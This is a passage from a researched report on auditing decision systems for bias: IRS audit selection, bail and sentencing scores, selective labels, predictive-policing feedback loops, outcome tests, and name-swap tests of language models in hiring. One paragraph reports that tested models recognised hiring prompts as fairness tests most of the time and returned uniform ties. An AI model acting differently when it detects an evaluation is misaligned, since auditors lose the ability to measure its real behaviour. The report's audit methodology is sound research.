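An agency could defend its choices by arguing that it must pursue the errors the law makes it responsible for and that its budget limits what it can check. Both arguments have some merit in the tax case. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper by official estimates, and the advisory committee reports that Congress and two federal watchdogs pressed the IRS to audit more claimants.

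But the legal duty is narrower than the policy. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in effect forces the IRS to conduct a minimum number of random EITC audits. It does not set the number of ordinary audits. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress has not required the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting, which the agency also has a duty to pursue. A quarter of the EITC's $64 billion annual cost is $16 billion, while the IRS projects $539 billion in underreported tax for 2022, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). That larger figure covers many kinds of taxpayer, some of whom are much harder to audit.

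The argument from cost is stronger. In the simulated averages, an audit aimed at overclaimed credits finds about $180 for each dollar the IRS spends, and one aimed at total underreported tax finds about $29. A manager with a fixed budget and plenty of similar returns to choose from would therefore keep sending letters about credits claimed for children. But an audit aimed at total underreported tax finds about $4,200 more and costs about $310 more, so it would usually be worth paying for from the perspective of the government as a whole. The IRS cannot switch to these audits quickly, because they require examiners who understand business accounts. Between 2010 and 2019 it lost 25% to 40% of the examiners who conduct audits in person, compared with 15% of those who work by mail.

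The budget doesn't explain the whole racial gap in audits, either. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the share of audits involving substantial business income fixed, selecting for total underreported tax still produced a smaller gap than the IRS did. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts of credit, a difference that a duty to pursue overclaimed credits cannot justify.

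The cost figures also leave out what an audit costs the taxpayer. An audit is cheapest for the IRS when the taxpayer doesn't reply and loses the credit, and some of the taxpayers who lose it this way were entitled to it.

### What the IRS changed

In letters to Congress, Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged the disparity and promised to reduce it. He said the agency would conduct fewer audits of refundable credits, change how its risk scores used information about where children live, and test two new ways of selecting EITC returns.

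The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%, while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. Fewer EITC audits mean fewer Black taxpayers under audit, but the cut alone does not make selection among claimants more equal. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates, it would have audited 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap would have been half as large, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

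The agency also introduced a new scoring model in 2024. One of the two pilots tries machine learning as an alternative to the Dependent Database. The other, which began in August 2024, uses mail audits to check business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits. It tests whether the IRS can pursue larger amounts of underreported tax without paying for visits by examiners.

When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from either pilot and no measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity. It agreed to define measures and monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS exclude people who never replied when it calculates the no-change rate. The IRS accepted all six, and GAO's page lists them as open, with updates from January 2025.

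Since then the agency has lost many of the staff it would need for more complex audits. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Taxgirl reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025 than in 2024. The extra tax it proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from mail audits rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $7.7 billion in 2025. These figures don't show whether the racial gap has changed, but the simulations support moving away from mail audits, not toward them. In February 2026 a group of senators asked the IRS how it would keep enforcement from moving toward simple mail audits of low-income taxpayers, according to Fox Rothschild's *Group of U.S. Senators Sound Alarm About State of Federal Tax Enforcement* (2026).

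### Judges who depart from the recommendation

The IRS program selects most EITC audits without human review. In courts, a judge usually makes the final decision, so a disparity can also arise from how judges use a score.

Kentucky has used a formula to score defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail, a payment required for release from jail, for defendants below a certain score. Because the score was already in use, the economist Albright could study the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the prediction.

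The study compares how bail decisions changed for defendants below the cut-off with how they changed for defendants above it. Suppose the share released without money bail rises from 30% to 48% below the cut-off and from 15% to 18% above it. The 3-point rise above the cut-off suggests how much the share below it would have risen without the recommendation. The recommendation's effect is therefore 15 points, or half of the original 30%. In the real data, Albright also found that the recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%.

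If judges had used the system only to improve their predictions, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. Albright attributes the change to lower personal risk for lenient judges, who can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime.

Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. If, for example, judges follow the recommendation for 70% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants, then 30% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants will face money bail, even though the formula treated them identically. An auditor who examines only the scores and the cut-off will miss this disparity. The disparity doesn't prove prejudice, because judges may know relevant facts that the score omits.

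In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reports that people with higher scores got longer sentences, people with lower scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard Data Science Initiative, 2021), the instructions stated that the tool was meant to lower the prison population, and there were racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

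Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge may think a young defendant deserves leniency even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Such departures can be reasonable, so requiring judges to always follow the score would not obviously improve decisions. A court can instead record the score, the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any departure, so that an auditor can compare how often judges depart from the recommendation for each group.

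## Tracking how decisions shape the next data

A court can log every score and decision and still not know what a detained defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to show how a model becomes hard to evaluate when the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are observed. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid.

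The gaps matter more because the decisions were not random. A lender approves the applicants it considers safest, so the people with known outcomes differ from the people who will apply next. Most lenders cannot measure this difference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) could measure it because a small-loan company had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the company had approved in the usual way.

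A model therefore performs better in tests on past approvals than it will in use. In one of the team's simulations, such a test suggested that 1.4% of the loans a model picked would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), these tests also misstate how fair a credit model is to applicants as a whole.

A lender can try to guess the missing outcomes, most crudely by assuming that everyone it refused would have defaulted. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on that assumption, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer only 67% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained without the refused applicants. More careful guesses improved the models only modestly, but they made testing much more accurate. The typical error in estimating how often a model ranks such pairs correctly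 fell from about 12 percentage points to 1.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when nothing relevant is hidden from the analyst. One reason is that these corrections give extra weight to rare cases, which cannot help if a lender has never approved a certain kind of applicant. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with experts' consistent judgments. This works only if the experts are right, and a prejudice they all share would also make their judgments consistent.

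### How last year's checks shape this year's records

When an organization retrains its model on the outcomes it has seen, it creates a feedback loop, because its earlier decisions determined whose outcomes it could see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which every model in a certain range accepts only one type of person. The new data then include only that type, so they cannot show whether the model was wrong about the people it refused.

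The benefits office found 50 errors in 1,000 checks of group A and 100 in 2,000 checks of group B, although 5% of claims in each group were wrong. The table shows three ways to allocate its next 3,000 checks.

| Rule | Checks in A | Checks in B | Errors found in A | Errors found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by recorded errors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Send all to the group with more recorded errors | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 150 |
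| Share by estimated true errors | 1,500 | 1,500 | 75 | 75 |

If the office divides its checks in proportion to recorded errors, the disparity persists. The office again finds 50 errors in A and 100 in B, which seems to confirm last year's figures. If it sends every check to B, the disparity grows, and that year's record contains no errors from A.

Dividing each count by the share of claimants checked gives the true 500 errors in each group (50 / 0.10 and 100 / 0.20). But after a year without checks in A, the calculation becomes 0 / 0, and no formula can recover A's error rate from that year's file.

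### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known studies of feedback loops concern predictive policing. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. They based the estimates on a national health survey and a simulated population resembling Oakland's. Drug use seemed fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

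The researchers then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of forecasting software, on the police records for each day of 2011. Its predictions would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

The algorithm produced this result only by passing on an existing disparity. There was no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the areas it was already targeting.

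Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, that it does not forecast drug crime, and that people may use drugs away from home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports without an arrest. The study used drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, which Lum considered more likely than dealing to happen near home. These are good answers about the comparison with drug use, but the 20% increase is still an assumption, so the simulation does not show how much extra crime real patrols would record.

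### Why small differences can run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that color to the urn.

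When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With *n*<sub>r</sub> red and *n*<sub>b</sub> black balls at the start, this value follows a Beta(*n*<sub>r</sub>, *n*<sub>b</sub>) distribution. If the urn started with the benefits office's 50 and 100 recorded errors, the share of checks going to A would probably settle between 26% and 41%, when the right share is 50%.

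When the crime rates differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate. Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. To see why B ends up with all the patrols, suppose also that the police follow a simpler rule, starting with equal patrols and then dividing each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's discoveries. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% a year, so B, which has 52% of the crime, gets 72% of patrols after 10 years and 99% after 50.

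Forecasting software usually also uses crimes that residents report, which weakens the loop because these reports depend less on where the police go. For two Oakland areas where the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%, the urn model sent every patrol to the busier area when it counted only crimes that officers discovered. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share. But this calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which was not true in Bogotá.

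Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, they drop 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, both areas then add the same number of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. When the researchers applied this to PredPol's algorithm in a simulation, its forecasts varied noisily around the correct split. The correction accounts for how often police visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers record minor offenses in B that they would ignore in A, the bias remains.

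### Predictive policing and hot spots in Baltimore

A city that rejects predictive software still has to decide where to send its officers. Many police forces use hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places where recent crimes cluster. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) uses crime records from Baltimore to compare the two approaches.

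The researchers simulated 300 days of patrols with PredPol's algorithm and with two hot-spot methods, one using a month of past crimes and the other using at least a year. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The simulation added detected crimes to the data for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran it 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without residents' reports.

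On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighborhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread among neighborhoods over time in all eight settings, while this happened in six settings with the one-month hot-spot method and three with the longer one. On the last day, the longer hot-spot method was the most accurate in six settings. A trial of a few months could therefore favor PredPol even if it would do worse over several years.

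The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol shifted police presence toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. When it used all crimes, it shifted police presence mostly toward white neighborhoods, which is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's study would suggest.

The simulation treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes in Baltimore, so it could not detect bias that was already in the records. It also gave every neighborhood the same 40% reporting rate and assumed that patrols did not deter crime. The results are more useful for comparing how the methods behave than for judging whether any of them would be fair in Baltimore.

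### What a field trial found

There is less evidence from real deployments. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that software often made far more predictions for neighborhoods that were not mostly white. This is evidence of a disparity, but it does not show whether feedback caused or widened it.

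*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Every day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas. Either an algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the areas, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Black people made up 41.0% of arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days when analysts chose the target areas and 40.6% on days when the algorithm chose them. The racial shares of arrests did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). Police made nearly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days (326, compared with 169), but reported crime there was also higher, and arrests per crime did not rise.

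Inside the target areas, Black people accounted for 49% of arrests with the analysts' maps and 56% with the algorithm's. The difference was not significant after adjusting for division (p = 0.40), but there were so few arrests that the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested, but it provides little evidence about feedback loops. Each division switched at random between the analysts' maps and the algorithm's from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the police records could have affected both. The forecasts also relied on reported crimes rather than arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure stops or test whether the arrests were already biased. They disclosed in the published version that two of them had co-founded PredPol and were directors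 of the company.

### Random checks, weights and logs

The most reliable defense is to reserve some checks for people chosen at random, as the IRS does with some of its audits. Suppose an office makes 3,000 checks a year, and targeted checks find errors in 15% of cases while random checks find them in 5%. If every check is targeted, the office will find 450 errors. If 300 are random, it will find 420, or 30 fewer. If the population consists of two groups of equal size, each will get only about 150 random checks a year, so the office may need to combine several years of data to compare them.

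Random approvals can cost a lender more. At the rates in Kozodoi and colleagues' data, 100 randomly approved loans include 27 more bad loans than 100 ordinary approvals. A lender can limit its losses by making these loans small. It can also limit them by choosing only among applicants just below the cut-off, but then it learns nothing about applicants far below it.

An office that knows each person's chance of being checked can also weight its results:

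estimated errors = sum, over all errors found, of 1 / chance of checking that claim

This does not require extra checks, but every claim must have some chance of being checked, and very small chances make the estimate unstable. For example, if the office checks only 10 of the 10,000 claimants in A, each error it finds counts as 1,000. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the true number of errors is 500, but about 60% of the time the office will find none and estimate that A has none. The rest of the time, it will estimate at least 1,000.

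Nobody can calculate these weights later unless the office logs why it opened each case. Each entry should give the reason (a random draw, a score, a tip or an employee's suspicion), the score, the model version and the chance of selection. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a lender can change its model without making the missing outcomes harder to correct for, if it documents every change and its approval policy is completely known. If staff refuse people because of information not in the file, such as a court judgment, the correction becomes much less reliable.

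Logging takes staff time, and employees may choose whichever reason is quickest to enter. The log also stores suspicions about people who did nothing wrong, so the office needs to restrict access and set a deletion date. But if it deletes the reasons and keeps the outcomes, it can no longer correct the data.

### The objection to choosing people by chance

People checked at random may have to find documents or wait for a payment, even though they have given the office no reason for suspicion. Targeted checks also place this burden on innocent people. If they find errors in 15% of cases, 85 of every 100 people checked have made no error, and the same groups may face checks year after year. Random checks spread the burden more evenly. An office can reduce the burden by continuing payments during the check and asking only for documents it doesn't already have.

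Randomly refusing people something they need is harder to justify. A lender that refuses good applicants by chance harms them and learns nothing about whether they would have repaid. Random approvals provide that information, but a borrower who cannot repay may end up with debts and a worse credit record.

Releasing defendants at random could endanger people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Researchers can sometimes avoid doing so because courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would detain. Comparing the judges' cases gives some information about what detained defendants would have done if released, but not about defendants whom every judge would detain.

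## Testing a system when its records may be biased

Many organizations neither check people at random nor log why they opened each case, so auditors often have to test a system using records that may be biased. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues give organizations four steps: list the algorithms in use, screen each one for bias, retrain or drop the biased ones, and set up a permanent team to prevent new bias. The table divides the screening step into smaller steps, using the benefits office as the example.

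| Audit step | In the benefits office | In the *Playbook* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the outcome of interest | A wrong claim, whether or not anyone found it | Screening: the "ideal target" |
| 2. List who made each variable, and how | Errors come from checks, and unchecked claims count as correct | Screening: the "actual target", meaning the label |
| 3. Choose the groups | A and B, using an entry from before the check | Screening |
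| 4. Choose the measures | Selection rates, calibration, errors per check | Screening |
| 5. Compare with an outcome the system did not use | Results of random checks | Screening: a diagnostic chart |
| 6. Test assumed recording gaps | How much likelier would recording have to be in B to explain the difference? | No equivalent |
| 7. Report what nobody could test | Errors that the checkers also miss | Partly, in the documentation rules |

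The first two steps can take some investigation. Obermeyer and colleagues imagine an auditor asking a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts. The team leader answers that it predicts risk. The auditor finds out that it predicts a year's medical costs only by reading the developer's promotional material.

The right measure depends on which mistake does more harm. If a care program with few places admits a patient who doesn't need it, someone else loses the place, so the *Playbook* compares the health of patients with equal scores. In an emergency department, quickly examining a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, but missing an urgent case can be fatal. At one hospital, the team therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss. The existing triage system caught these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black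 patients.

### How a biased system passes

The benefits office's model gives people in group A an average score of 0.5% and people in group B an average of 1.0%. These scores match the error rates in the office's records, so the model passes a calibration test even though the true error rate is 5% in both groups.

Suppose the office uses the scores to check 10% of A and 20% of B. The ratio of these selection rates is one half, well below the old 80% rule of thumb, so comparing them will indicate a problem. However, the ratio would be the same if people in B really made twice as many errors, so the auditor can't use it to identify what is wrong. The auditor can use the errors found per check, because the office's original checks were random within each group and found errors in 5% of cases in both.

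An audit can even introduce bias if the auditor assumes the records are accurate. Suppose an earlier version of the model gave everyone a score of 0.75%, the average recorded error rate. That version rightly treated the two groups alike, but an auditor would report that it overstated the risk in A and understated it in B. If the office responded by adding the group variable, the new model would pass the test and send twice as many checks to B as to A.

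Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, describe in general terms how making a model fit each group's labels better can make it less fair with respect to the outcome of interest when the label is biased. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated lending. As the researchers made the repayment label more biased, the model stayed calibrated to the label but became less calibrated to actual repayment.

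An auditor can expose this bias by checking the scores against a second outcome. The auditor sorts people into bands by score and plots the average of the second outcome in each band, separately for each group. If the lines differ, people with the same score have different average need or risk depending on their group. Using this method, researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score from the health-cost algorithm.

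Mhasawade and colleagues show that this inference is valid if the second outcome is caused by the outcome of interest, as high blood sugar is caused by diabetes, and does not differ between groups for any other reason. A gap between groups in the second outcome at equal scores then implies a gap in the outcome of interest. But the absence of a gap does not prove that the system is fair, because a noisy second outcome can hide a real difference.

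Obermeyer and colleagues recommend trying several additional outcomes, since each has its own weaknesses. For example, the diagnoses and laboratory results in the health-cost study exist only for patients who saw a doctor.

One organization set out to collect blood sugar results missing from its records. It trained a model on patients who had taken the test and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. This is a good way to find people with undiagnosed diabetes, but it would not show how common diabetes is among all untested patients.

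### Errors per check when checks are targeted

Suppose that the office stops choosing people at random and instead checks everyone whose chance of an error is above 10%, and that it judges these chances correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People above the threshold, all checked | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an error for each of them | 60% | 30% |
| Errors found | 300 | 300 |
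| Errors among everyone else | 200 | 200 |
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors per check | 60% | 30% |

The office uses the same threshold for everyone, and both groups make the same number of errors, but checks in B find an error only half as often as checks in A because errors are easier to predict in A. An auditor who sees this difference might wrongly conclude that the office checks people in B on weaker suspicion. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination would show up in how the office treats people near the threshold, while the number of errors found per check is an average over everyone above it.

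*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that the same figures can fit opposite conclusions. In its example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. Officers might be searching red drivers when the chance of contraband is above 30% and blue drivers only when it is above 35%, which disadvantages red drivers. But the figures would be identical if the thresholds were 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which disadvantages blue drivers, and the risks were spread differently within the groups.

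Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose comparing both search rates and success rates across groups. If police search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, the group probably faces a lower threshold for being searched. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion is correct under one main condition: the group's share of the people at each level of risk must steadily rise or steadily fall as risk increases.

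The benefits office does not meet this condition, because everyone with a 30% risk is in B and everyone with a 60% risk is in A, so the combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination there. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. But their check of the condition relied on recorded outcomes, so biased records could affect that check too.

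### Which measure detects which fault

| Measure | Unequal recording | Label bias | Faulty inputs | Faulty group labels | Biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Possible alarm, no cause | Possible alarm, no cause | Possible alarm, no cause | No | Possible alarm, no cause |
| False positive and false negative rates | No | No | Often, if the label is sound | No | Partly |
| Calibration to the recorded outcome | No | No | Often, if the label is sound | No | No |
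| Errors found per check | Yes, if checks are random | No | No | No | Partly, under Gaebler and Goel's condition |
| Second outcome at equal scores | Yes, if it lacks the same gap | Yes, if it lacks the same bias | Often | No | No |
| Changing only the name | No | No | Only the effect of the name | Does not use them | No |

Selection rates can also be misleading. The health-cost algorithm selected Black patients more often than white patients, although it understated Black patients' needs. False positive and false negative rates can reveal that an agency uses different thresholds for two groups, but they also differ when the groups have different base rates. Calibration concerns only the scores, so it can't detect a problem in how the agency uses them.

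Faulty group labels affect every measure that sorts real people into groups. An auditor can detect these errors only by comparing the labels with a better source, such as a sample of self-reports. Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied how much small faults in the data could distort these measures. They trained models on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, then calculated the largest possible gap between groups if some labels were wrong or some people were missing.

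Selection rates were the most robust measure because they do not depend on the outcome. Error rates were more fragile, and predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged people to have the outcome in every group, was the most fragile. In one dataset, a model trained to have equal error rates could have had the largest possible gap between groups with at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing. That is a worst case, and the true gap could be much smaller.

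Fawkes and colleagues also describe a fault that even perfect records would not reveal. Suppose a bank charges one group higher interest, which makes that group's loans harder to repay. The bank records the extra defaults correctly, but its own policy caused them. In 85% of the datasets, the organization's other policies could have influenced the outcome in this way.

### Changing only the name

In a correspondence test, researchers submit applications that differ only in a detail such as a name or pronoun. They first used the method on human employers. One field experiment at 108 large US companies found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively white names than for applicants with distinctively Black names.

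Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave a similar test to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, so

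gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.9 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models with 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and emergency care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. Being first on the list improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, at least about as much as any group of names did.

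When four applications were identical except for the name, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications as tied when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models' answers masked a racial preference. But a test that always ends in a tie can't measure a preference either. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed in applications of different quality, after which the models described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

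Two of the study's precautions would be useful in any audit. First, the researchers added artificial disparities to the rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Second, they checked whether each racial group's names appeared on equally good applications. In one part of the study, application quality differed between the groups, and correcting this reduced an apparent racial gap from 0.32 to 0.01.

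The results of a bias test can change with the setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added a company's name, location and culture to the prompts given to four models. All four became biased, by up to 11% in favor of interviewing Black candidates, even though the prompts told them not to discriminate. An employer should therefore test its system with the exact prompts and documents it uses.

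A model that ignores names may still infer a person's group from the rest of the application. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues barely changed the ratios between groups' selection rates, and a simple model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models identified the applicant's ethnic or cultural group in about 76% of de-identified résumés. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German résumés written by language models, gender was still easy to recover after anonymization but ethnicity was not.

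Even a model that can't infer anyone's group may have learned from a biased label. Suppose managers marked down employees who had taken career breaks, and a hiring model trained on their ratings deducts 10 points for a break. If 30% of women and 5% of men have taken one, women lose 3 points on average and men lose half a point. Changing "Emma" to "Thomas" doesn't affect the score because the break is still on the résumé. Changing a patient's recorded race wouldn't have affected the health-cost algorithm's score either, because race was not one of its inputs.

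A correspondence test also can't show whether an employer has chosen a fair cut-off. When GPT-3.5 rated the original Texas applications from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5, but white applicants were more likely to get at least a 4. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but it illustrates how the cut-off can determine which group is more likely to pass, even if names don't affect the ratings.

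### How large a recording gap would have to be

An auditor who has no second outcome can still calculate how biased the records would have to be to explain away a disparity. This is called sensitivity analysis. If two groups have the same true rate and the records contain no false cases, then

recorded rate in B / recorded rate in A = chance of recording in B / chance of recording in A

In the benefits office, the recorded error rate is 1.0% in B and 0.5% in A, a ratio of 2. The disparity would disappear if a wrong claim were twice as likely to enter the records in B as in A, so the auditor has to find out whether that gap is plausible. The office's log shows that it checked 20% of B and 10% of A, which explains the whole disparity. If the office had checked B only 1.2 times as often as A, B's true error rate would still be about 1.7 times A's (2 / 1.2).

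Even a small gap between recorded and actual reoffending can change the result of a fairness test. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data. It overestimated white offenders' risk of a new arrest relative to Black offenders' risk. In the records, 13,552 of 31,607 white offenders had reoffended. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being caught, the score could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. Those hidden cases would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders (1,001 / 14,553).

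The 6.9% figure assumes that the records missed no Black reoffenders, so it is best understood as an extra gap for white offenders. The missed reoffenders would also have to fall in particular score bands. The figure is therefore the smallest gap that could explain the result, and the study does not show that such a gap exists.

Missing records can also change the result of a test that a system has passed. The COMPAS score passed a calibration test for race, but it would have failed if the records had missed just 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. Fogliato and colleagues also tested what would happen if white defendants had really reoffended as often as Black defendants. For most ways of distributing the unrecorded reoffenders, the disparities in error rates became larger.

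*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) proposes a simpler test: flip some of the labels and see how much the measured disparity changes. An auditor who suspects unequal recording should flip labels in only one group, since flipping them evenly across groups would not imitate the problem. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding others, to show which ones the conclusion depends on. The audit report can then state how large a recording gap would overturn its conclusion, and list what nobody could test.

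### Whether auditors should question the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that auditors should also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits or is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. Otherwise, an organization can turn a political choice into a technical target, have an auditor approve it, and present the result as neutral. They call this "bias laundering".

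Their main example is the health-cost algorithm. They write that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%. That figure comes from the simulation, and no retrained model reached it. The example still supports their argument, because an auditor could find the fault only by asking what the program was for.

*To Stop Algorithmic Bias, We First Have to Define It* (Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer, 2021) favors a standard based on whether an algorithm's predictions are accurate and equitable, which would make oversight simpler. A narrow audit has other advantages. A second auditor can repeat the calculations, but no calculation can settle whether a tax agency should prioritize wrongly claimed credits or hidden income. Auditors also have no democratic mandate to overrule a lawful policy, and those paid by the organization they audit may be reluctant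 to challenge its aims.

Even a narrow audit has to consider the objective, because an auditor can't judge whether predictions are accurate without knowing what they are supposed to predict. Auditors can document who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. They can also estimate how each alternative would affect each group, as the simulations of IRS audits did. They can leave the choice of objective to officials, legislators or courts.

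## What required and published audits have found

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). These audits only compare how often a hiring tool selects people from each group. Audits of benefit systems in the Netherlands and Britain have gone further in some respects, mostly after journalists or campaigners found a problem.

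### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's law on automated employment decision tools covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

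The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post one below the old 0.8 rule of thumb and keep using the tool.

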